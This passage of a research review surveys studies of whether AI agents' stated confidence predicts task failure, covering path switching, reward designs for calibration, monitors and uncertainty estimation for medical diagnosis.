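| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Programmers in the team tended to finish their own part and leave problems in other parts unfixed, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the complete program and could change any part of it. The lead ran on the same model as its teammates, so it brought no independent knowledge. Most of its benefit came from getting the team to test the program and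 fix the problems found.

The 84% figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to the number of sepsis cases each program had missed, although it had to support each label with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. An operator therefore can't predict a team's safety from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

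### Deciding what to check

The main reply to this view is that permissions and approvals don't remove the need to estimate risk. If an agent asks permission for every action, people start to approve requests without reading them, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue. The paper describes a design that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. To sort actions this way, someone has to judge in advance how much damage each action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

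Even reversibility is partly a matter of judgement. Of 148 draft ratings by Waghmare and Sufi, only 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a stricter class when one of the pair reviewed them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

Reversibility also doesn't help rank actions within a class. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 medication orders a day and doctors have time to review 50. Nobody can undo a dose, so all the orders belong to the same class. Without a risk score, the doctors would have to pick the 50 at random, like the doctor with the constant 70% forecast in the first section.

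The hospital could base that score on past error rates for each drug, or on a separate model, instead of getting it from the agent. Lin and colleagues regard permissions and confidence scores as complementary, because a coarse but reliable permission can limit the worst harm when the finer estimate is wrong. The hospital can also reserve a few of the 50 reviews for orders chosen at random, which could reveal kinds of error that the score misses.

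## Can an agent foresee its own failure in time to act on it?

A warning helps only if it comes while someone can still act on it. Most direct tests of whether agents can give such warnings date from 2026. In web research, an agent's confidence in its finished answer is a good guide to whether the answer is right, but its confidence halfway through a task usually predicts the outcome poorly.

### Confidence before, during and after a task

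*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) compares models' forecasts with their results on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated the probability that it would solve a task and, separately, attempted it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at ranking tasks they could solve above tasks they couldn't.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied longer jobs in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the first agent's chance of success. It saw the task with the original code, part of the first agent's run, or the finished change. It could read files but not run the program's tests.

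The three models solved 35%, 22% and 27% of the tasks. After reviewing the finished work, they put the average chance of success at 73%, 77% and 61%. Their estimates distinguished successes from failures only slightly better than random guessing. Forecasts made before any work started did slightly better for all three models, though with only 100 tasks those differences could be luck. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent that saw only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, because the right setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. The agent that saw the finished change gave it 82%, but the change failed.

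Agents' confidence usually fell in the middle of a run, but by similar amounts whether the run later succeeded or failed. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more in the successful runs. A monitor that reacted to falling confidence would therefore have interrupted both kinds of run.

For agents doing web research, signals of failure were much more accurate at the final step than earlier. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on BrowseComp, its Chinese version, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt, and stated its confidence at every step. At the final step, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85, better than every score based on token probabilities. No signal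 exceeded 0.60 halfway through an attempt, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. A trained classifier that combined five signals didn't improve on stated confidence alone.

The table gives the AUROC of the forecasts in both studies. The last three rows come from TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer.

| Model and task | Before starting | Halfway | At the end |
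|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, programming | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, programming | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, programming | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Five open models, web research (average) | – | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7, command line | – | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, command line | – | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, command line | – | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The end-of-task results probably differ because of what the agent could check in each case. A research agent that has found a page naming the right person has direct evidence for its answer, and an agent at the command line sees what its commands do, but the reviewers in the programming study had to judge a program without running it.

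Oh and colleagues found weak results in customer service, with AUROC between 0.47 and 0.69, partly because they averaged each score over all the agent's turns, which dilutes a signal concentrated in the last turn. In the web research tests, averaging stated confidence over the whole run lowers its AUROC to about 0.71. One of the models in the customer-service test also completed 96.5% of its telecom tasks, so its AUROC there depends on a handful of failures.

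An alarm with an AUROC of 0.60 interrupts many runs that would have succeeded. On average, 62 of every 100 research runs failed. An alarm that sounded halfway through a run whenever confidence was below 80% would have caught about 38 of those failures, but also interrupted about 18 of the 38 runs that were going to succeed. Checking at the end with a threshold of 90% would have caught about 47 failures and flagged only about 6 correct answers.

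### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of early confidence to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster from the 1940s to the 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It switched to headmasters who had taught Nobel laureates (60%), then combined the two clues (55%), which led it to the right man with a final confidence of 95%. Its confidence fell three times in a row in a successful run because the early figures were about searches it later dropped.

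Li and colleagues counted such switches by searching the runs for phrases like "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese version and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The BrowseComp average was 8.5 switches per run. The phrases missed about a quarter of the switches in 200 runs labelled by hand, so the true numbers are higher.

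Confidence was nearly unrelated to the outcome before the last switch and became more informative with each step after it. Question difficulty alone could explain this pattern, since harder questions might both lead to more switches and make confidence less reliable. Li and colleagues therefore divided one model's BrowseComp questions into three levels of difficulty. AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 for hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 for medium ones, and from 0.57 to 0.77 for easy ones, measured just before the last switch and five steps after it.

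Difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the result. Closeness to the end of the run may also contribute, because steps after the last switch come late, when the agent has gathered more evidence regardless of the switch. A live monitor also can't use this result directly, because nobody knows during a run whether the latest switch will be the last.

Agents switch less when their actions have lasting effects. Unlike a web search, a command may delete a file or change a program, and the agent then has to work with the result. On TerminalBench, half the runs contained a switch, with an average of about two per run. Confidence halfway through a run also predicted the outcome better there, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that early doubts predict the outcome better when early actions limit later ones.

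If they are right, an agent's confidence might warn of failure earlier in treatment, which changes the patient, than in a search of the medical literature. But the programming tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' study also involved lasting changes, and forecasts made partway through were mostly close to chance. A separate reviewer made those forecasts, not the agent doing the work, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

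### Overconfidence late in a run

Halfway through the research runs, the agents' average stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. This gap overstates the problem because the prompt asked how likely the next step was to return useful information, and a search can easily be useful in a run that ends with a wrong answer. By the last step, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still well above the success rate. With two other prompts, both about the final answer, confidence was also poor at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones early on and much better at the end.

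Lin and colleagues took a more suitable approach by having the agent estimate, at every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. The next table shows how many percentage points those forecasts were above or below the actual success rate of the runs that reached the same step. The fact questions required combining information from several articles and had a limit of six steps. The household tasks came from ALFWorld and had a limit of 50 steps.

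| Model and task | Tasks completed | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, fact questions | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, fact questions | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were much more overconfident late in a run than early. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but had about twice the calibration error (0.248 compared with 0.125). Gemini's late overconfidence of 61 points is based on only 13 forecasts, so its exact size is uncertain. The trend is hard to see in Qwen2.5-32B's overall error because forecasts that were too low early in a run partly cancelled forecasts that were too high later.

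Much of the drift arises because successful runs tend to finish early. Qwen2.5-32B correctly answered 77% of the fact questions it finished in three steps, but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. An agent still working at step six should therefore be far less confident than it was at step one, but these agents didn't lower their forecasts enough.

Lin and colleagues also built a forecaster that used only the number of steps taken. On the household tasks, it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.533 for the agent's own forecast. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293. A score below 0.5 means that the agent tended to be more confident when it failed, so a monitor that relied on this agent's forecasts would have done worse than one that didn't use them.

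Recalibration didn't solve this. It reduced Llama's calibration error to almost zero by giving nearly every forecast the same value, which made the forecasts as unhelpful as the constant 70% in the first section. The step count was less useful on fact questions, where most runs had a similar length. On those questions, it came close to Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts and did worse than Gemini's. Developers can easily check whether stated confidence predicts failure better than a step count on their own tasks.

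The agents' confidence gave little warning of early mistakes either. Lin and colleagues used the ALFWorld simulator's built-in planner to find the first action in each run that lengthened the remaining route to the goal. This mistake came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Average confidence in that action was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. In about 60% of the runs with such a mistake, the agent later got as close to its goal as it had been before the mistake. But only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's runs succeeded after a first mistake, because recovering used up the steps they needed to finish.

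### Hard tasks and failing runs

A forecast can outperform a step counter without distinguishing failed from successful attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a forecaster ignores the runs and assigns a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the easy task and a 90% risk to every attempt at the hard one. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within each task, because all attempts at the same task have the same score.

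In a large benchmark, nearly all the comparisons used to calculate the AUROC are between runs of different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed several large collections of repeated attempts and found that more than 99.93% of comparisons were between different tasks or between different models on the same task. A forecaster given only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. They also cite a forecaster that reached 0.841 before any attempt, using only features of the task.

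They then compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Early in a run, the monitors they tested, including published systems and probes that read the model's internal activations, had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. The scores were higher later in the run and for weaker agents.

Knowing that a task is hard is still useful, because a hospital could send difficult types of cases to a specialist or a stronger model before the agent starts. But it doesn't help the hospital decide which of two attempts at the same case to interrupt. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed runs with a fixed computing budget, dividing the budget by task difficulty worked better than stopping runs that looked likely to fail. Stopping early was worthwhile only if the AUROC for predicting failure within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

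This also affects the 0.85 for web research, which combines questions of very different difficulty. Some of that figure must come from agents being less confident on hard questions. Within each difficulty level, the results are 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after the last switch, which suggests that a good part of the signal would remain after accounting for difficulty. The command-line results also need to be checked within difficulty levels before anyone treats them as early warnings about particular runs.

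### Restarting and intervening

Restarting worked better than intervening during a run in the one direct comparison, and the timing of the signal helps explain why. Li and colleagues compared AUQ, which makes the agent reflect when its confidence drops during a run, with BrowseConf, which starts again after a low-confidence answer. When both used the same average number of steps, counting reflection and repeated attempts, BrowseConf gave more correct answers with both models tested on all three research benchmarks. Its accuracy also kept rising as it was allowed more attempts.

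Li and colleagues give two explanations. An agent's confidence midway through a run is too weak a signal for identifying which runs need help, and the agents already abandon unpromising searches without being told to. A forced reflection may therefore interrupt a recovery that was about to happen.

Reflection can still be useful despite this comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with AUQ on household tasks, it turned failure into success on 14.3% of tasks and success into failure on 3.6%, which gives the net gain of 10.7 points reported earlier. Research questions also suit restarting unusually well, because a failed search does no harm. An agent that prescribes drugs needs a check immediately before each prescription, however confident it is.

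A second model that monitors the agent may give somewhat earlier warnings. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the observer's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence did better, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the observer. The test was small and used only one pair of models, and some of the observer's early advantage may again come from recognising hard questions.

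### Why agents are overconfident

The tools an agent uses can change its confidence independently of its accuracy. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 3 billion parameters either a search engine for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics. They looked only at questions the model got wrong both with and without the tool. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 88% without search, 90% with search, and 95% after training to use search. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it was 97% without the code interpreter, 92% with it, and 87% after training to use it.

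Their explanation is that a search engine nearly always returns something, and the model treats finding a relevant page as evidence that its answer is right, whereas a code interpreter returns an error message when a program fails. A diagnostic agent uses both kinds of tool. A literature search for lymphoma returns articles about lymphoma whether or not the patient has the disease, while a dose calculator can reject an impossible body weight. The experiment used one small model, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

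Training is another cause. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common ways of grading language models reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally capable one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Developers who train or select models by such scores will tend to get models that guess.

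They propose stating a confidence level $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With probability $p$ of being right, a guess then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. At $t = 0.9$ a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of −8. The rule makes the model follow the same sort of threshold as Chow's.

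The same incentive affects agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user and admitting that it couldn't help. Rewarding only good decisions raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 72.5%. But the share of its wrong decisions made with low uncertainty, measured by token probabilities, rose from 34.5% to 70.2%, which made the remaining mistakes harder to detect.

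Simple remedies have had mixed results. Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to look for bugs instead of asking them whether the work was correct. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT, the new prompt lowered confidence about equally in correct and incorrect work, and rescaling the original scores worked better, reducing the error to 0.01. For Claude, confidence fell more when the work was wrong, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though the rise could be due to chance. The bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

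### Training agents to give better forecasts

Developers can also make calibration part of the reward. Xuan and colleagues tested a reward for search agents that gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence:

$$R = Y - \lambda\,(q - Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $q$ is the stated confidence, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, calibration error for the 3-billion-parameter model on one set of factual questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091. But accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

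The formula suggests why. An agent that has probability $p$ of being right, and reports $p$ as its confidence, has an expected reward of $p - \lambda p(1-p)$. With $\lambda = 1$ this is $p^2$, so raising accuracy on a hard question from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01. The agent can avoid any penalty by giving a poor answer with zero confidence, and training rewards it little for improving. With $\lambda = 1/3$ the same improvement adds 0.07.

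Xuan and colleagues' preferred reward always gives a right answer at least 1 point and a wrong answer no more than 0, while accurate confidence still raises the reward in both cases. With this reward, the agent reached 45.5% accuracy on the same questions, with a calibration error of 0.303. It was much better calibrated than before and slightly more accurate, but still heavily overconfident.

Zhou and colleagues changed the reward for tool decisions in a similar way. Their method, TRUST, gives more reward for a correct decision when the model gives it a clearly higher token probability than a wrong one. Accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 72.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model was again more uncertain about its wrong decisions than its right ones. Direct answers when the model should have used a tool or asked a question fell from 24.8% to 5.1%, but hallucinated tool calls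 rose from 5.7% to 17.8%.

Both methods reward confidence in the current answer or decision. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained agents to forecast whether they would complete the task. The agent attempts each task several times and, at every step, states how likely that attempt is to succeed. After each attempt ends, training scores its forecasts against the result with the Brier score, which rewards honest forecasts.

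Hathidara first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on recorded runs. The AUROC of its forecasts rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 in text-based games and from 0.46 to 0.85 in a simulated online shop. A simple forecaster that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, better than the trained agent in the first two settings. After Hathidara removed the influence of those two factors, the trained agent still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained one was close to chance. Training had therefore added some information about the task or the run beyond those two factors.

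When the agent learned from its own live attempts at household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without loss of task success. The AUROC of its forecasts in the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward. Most of this gain came from recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. Distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained difficult, though there were some early signs of success in the text games. So far, training has mainly improved forecasts that help a hospital decide which cases to give an agent, and has done less to help it decide when to interrupt the agent.

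Developers could also train an agent to decide when to give up. Lin and colleagues describe a method that rewards an agent for giving up on runs that would have failed and penalises it for giving up on runs that would have succeeded. They also discuss distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The small model meets situations that the large one would have avoided or handled well, so confidence that was accurate for the large model may be too high for the small one. They found no study that measured this over whole agent runs.

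### Stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized models, and newer models have overtaken even the strongest of them. It is unclear whether more capable models forecast better. Of the five models Li and colleagues tested, Kimi K2.6 was the largest and most accurate, and it had the highest AUROC halfway through, at 0.67. But AUROC didn't rise consistently with size or accuracy among the other four. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, answered more questions correctly than GLM-4.7 but had a lower halfway AUROC. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Claude models became better from one version to the next at ranking tasks by their chance of success, while GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

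Greater ability can also make failures harder to foresee. A weak agent often fails in obvious ways, such as repeating a useless command. This may explain why Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found clearer signs of failure in weaker agents. When a strong agent fails, its work may look sound until the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro's higher accuracy and worse calibration are consistent with this, but these results come from one model on one set of short tasks.

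### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would have several of the most capable current models attempt every task perhaps 20 times each, so that researchers could compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. Half the tasks should allow the agent to start again without harm, as web research does. The other half should include actions with lasting effects, such as changing a live database or treating a simulated patient.

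A separate copy of the model would read the run so far at fixed steps, such as 5, 10 and 20, and estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed. Using a copy keeps the question from influencing the run. The steps must be fixed because nobody knows in advance when a run is halfway through. The researchers would compare these estimates with a simple forecast based only on the step number and how often the model has solved similar tasks.

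The next part would test whether anyone can use the warnings. When a forecast first falls below a threshold chosen in advance, the simulator would save the state of the run. The researchers would then randomly assign the run to continue alone, get help from an expert or restart with the same remaining budget. They would do the same at randomly chosen steps in other runs. If about half the runs succeed, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in success between two groups takes about 1,600 runs per group, which is feasible in a simulator.

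Agents can foresee failure early enough to matter if help given at the warnings raises success more than help at random steps and more than the same amount of help timed by the simple forecaster. On tasks that allow a fresh start, acting on the warnings should also work better than waiting for the final answer and restarting with the same total resources. But if the AUROC within each task stays near 0.55 until after the last irreversible action, designers should use confidence to choose tasks and check finished answers, and put fixed checks before every irreversible action.

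## Does uncertainty estimation work for AI diagnosis?

In most of the experiments in the previous section, a program or a reference answer could be used to check whether the agent had succeeded, but doctors seldom have such a check. On exam questions and the records of past patients, the better uncertainty estimates rank right diagnoses above wrong ones with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.86. They work much worse for identifying cases where the available facts are not enough for a diagnosis. The strongest clinical evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where the number used to decide how to handle each scan wasn't an uncertainty estimate.

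### Why diagnosis is hard to calibrate

Checking calibration requires the true diagnosis for each past case, and many patients never get one. If a woman with a fever recovers on antibiotics, nobody may establish whether she had endocarditis. Recorded diagnoses can also be wrong, which makes a good system look bad. Suppose an agent chooses between two diseases, states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but the hospital records the wrong disease in 10% of cases, independently of the agent's errors. The agent's diagnosis matches the record in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases, so the agent appears overconfident by 8 points even though it is calibrated.

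Grading an AI's diagnosis takes judgement even when the correct diagnosis is confirmed. Nori and colleagues had physicians check the grades that a language model gave to answers in their benchmark. On two sets of 56 diagnoses, the physicians disagreed with five grades in total, and thought four of those were too strict. When experts disagree about the correct label, researchers can record a probability for each possible label instead of choosing one. Lechuga López and colleagues cite a study that did this for breast cancer slides.

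Hospitals also follow up some patients more than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, the agent flags 80 of those 100, and only flagged patients get the confirming biopsy. The other 20 patients with the disease go home undiagnosed, so the hospital's records show no missed cases.

There are few cases of a rare disease on which to calibrate an agent's uncertainty estimates. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than 1% of patients with a disease, a hospital needs to test it on about 300 patients who have the disease, and the agent must miss none of them. If one in 1,000 people with the same symptoms has the disease, the hospital has to follow up about 300,000 people to find those 300 patients.

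A probability that is accurate at one hospital can be badly wrong at another. Suppose half of the patients with a certain symptom at a referral hospital have a serious illness, and for one set of findings the agent correctly gives a probability of 80%. Those findings multiply the odds of illness by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1. At a local clinic where only one in 50 patients with the symptom has the illness, the same findings raise the odds from 1:49 to 4:49, a probability of about 7.5%. An agent that still reported 80% would send many people without the illness for invasive tests.

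An agent that orders its own tests also affects the evidence behind its confidence. A confidence score tuned on complete records may be unreliable for a patient with only two test results, and past records contain only the tests someone chose to order. Missing results can also be clues. In early trials of the benchmark, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when asked for tests that the published case didn't mention. Nori and colleagues found that this reply revealed which lines of inquiry were wrong, so they replaced it with invented results consistent with the rest of the case. This removed the clue but made the patient records partly fictional.

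*A roadmap for medical large language models*, a 2026 review, points out that some errors also do far more damage than others. Calibration error and AUROC don't account for this. If an agent is wrong about 5 of 100 patients with chest pain, both measures can be the same whether it mistook heartburn for a pulled muscle or a heart attack for heartburn.

### Exam questions

Exam questions avoid most of these problems because each has an agreed answer. In 2025, Griot and colleagues used a set called MetaMedQA to argue that language models lack the awareness of their limits needed for reliable medical reasoning. Some of its questions don't include the right answer among the options, and others can't be answered at all. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeats the test on 1,373 questions with a small, older model and a much stronger one.

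| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Share of missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Share of unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The confidence of the stronger model, GPT-5.5, was a fairly good guide to whether its answer was right, so it is no longer accurate to say that language models in general can't judge their own accuracy. But GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions and was, on average, highly confident in its wrong answers. A diagnostic agent needs to recognise when it can't answer, because it starts nearly every case with too little information to make a diagnosis.

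Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They took questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and from a commercial question bank, and had a language model remove the details most important for finding the answer. They tested each question with and without those details, and with and without an option to abstain.

Human reviewers judged that the tested model should have abstained on 77.6% of a subset of the incomplete questions. It abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where it should have. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.4% of the time. These percentages fit a sample of just 49 questions, where abstaining was right for 38 and the model abstained on 7, 5 of them correctly. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 5 and 38 is too large to be chance.

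Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets. Removing essential facts made the sets only slightly larger, while adding an option to abstain had a much bigger effect. Part of that effect may occur because the model can assign probability to the extra option. Either way, these scores responded more to the question's format than to missing evidence. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode slightly reduced abstention.

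A model can also give the same wrong answer every time it is asked. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a model with 8 billion parameters answered each MedQA question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

When shown documents that argued against its answer, the model gave up 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. At those rates, it would drop about 14 to 27 of 100 wrong answers and 21 to 36 of 646 right ones, so most of the shared errors would remain. On MedQA, a score that combined many signals from the record of how the answers formed reached an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.512 for the final level of agreement.

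The system also sets a threshold that statistically limits the error rate among the questions it answers. With a limit of 15%, it answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Answering all of them would have kept the error rate under the limit, at 13.4%, but the system abstained on the rest because it had too few past questions to establish this statistically. With more calibration data from the same source, it could answer about nine in ten.

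Performance also varies between medical fields. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers per question, gave the best results overall. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was the best at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, but it was among the worst calibrated and answered only about half of the questions in the main medical specialties correctly. In paediatrics, the most accurate model was right 89% of the time but was less well calibrated than one that was right 85% of the time. A hospital therefore can't assume that a more accurate model will also have more reliable confidence estimates.

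Testoni and Calixto also tried a score that avoids repeated sampling by using a single answer. They measured the length of the model's written reasoning, counted the self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in it, and fitted a simple formula to convert these measures into a confidence. For two reasoning models, the score's AUROC was 0.79 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for semantic entropy. Its calibration error was 0.014 and 0.039, lower than that of semantic entropy in both models. The calibration comparison is uneven because they fitted the formula using the correct answers to 40% of the questions, while semantic entropy had no such tuning.

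### Coverage and the size of prediction sets

Testoni and Calixto also built prediction sets with a 90% coverage target for three 70-billion-parameter models, using four-option questions from six common specialties.

| Model | Coverage | Average set size | Lowest coverage in a specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 | 91.0% |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 | 86.2% |

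Llama-3.1-70B's sets were small but missed the coverage target in every specialty, which Testoni and Calixto attribute to overconfidence and a poor match between the calibration and test questions. The biomedical model reached the target overall but had the largest sets, and its coverage was lowest for infectious diseases, at 86.2%. Each specialty had at most 145 questions, so a model with a true coverage of 90% could easily score 2 or 3 points higher or lower by chance. The 86.2% is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but Llama's overall shortfall is probably real.

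The sets averaged 1.18 diagnoses and were nearly always a single answer on the exam, but they could become much longer, and harder for a doctor to use, in a clinic. The exam questions had only four options, one of which was always right, whereas a doctor seeing a patient with a fever has to consider dozens of illnesses.

Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, but this may not matter much. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 papers that apply conformal prediction to language models. Methods that used signals such as agreement between repeated answers came closer to their target coverage than methods based on token probabilities, and produced smaller prediction sets. The review covers many kinds of tasks and doesn't establish how these methods perform on patients.

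The clearest clinical result comes from a system that doesn't use a language model. In 2022 Henrik Olsson and colleagues added conformal prediction to a system that detects cancer in prostate biopsies. This reduced its errors on 794 biopsies from 14 to one, but the system marked 175 biopsies (22%) as too uncertain for a reliable answer, and these would go to a pathologist. The method also detected, even from small samples, when slides from a different laboratory or scanner didn't match the system's past cases. The tissue came from real patients, but the system's answers didn't affect their care.

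### Simulated patients

Language models that rival physicians on exams have done less well in simulated consultations and in a large study of real emergency-room encounters, according to *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* reports that a 2026 study of 21 language models in *JAMA Network Open* found their reasoning still limited for initial diagnosis. An agent has the least evidence at that stage, when identifying what is missing matters most.

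Nori and colleagues' benchmark tests the whole process, from a few opening sentences to a final diagnosis. The next table shows the cost of the visits and tests alongside the accuracy reported earlier. The AI systems all used OpenAI's o3 model and attempted all 304 cases. The 21 physicians, who couldn't search the internet or use other resources, attempted the 56 most recent.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
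|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel keeps probabilities for its three leading diagnoses, chooses the tests that best distinguish between them, and commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, the model treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

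This is good evidence that tracking several hypotheses improves the choice of tests. It doesn't establish that the probabilities were calibrated, because the benchmark scores only accuracy and cost. Every patient in the benchmark is ill, usually with an unusual condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. An agent that never considered a harmless explanation would score almost as well on this benchmark, but it could do a great deal of damage in a clinic.

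Later systems have tried to reduce costs further, but they differ in what they let an agent request. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) criticises free-form test requests as hard for clinicians to audit, so its agent chooses from a fixed hierarchy of evidence and learns when a further type of evidence is worth its cost. *GraphDx* (2026) keeps open-ended conversation with simulated patients and excludes systems with fixed test lists from its comparisons as incompatible. Results from the two kinds of system are therefore hard to compare.

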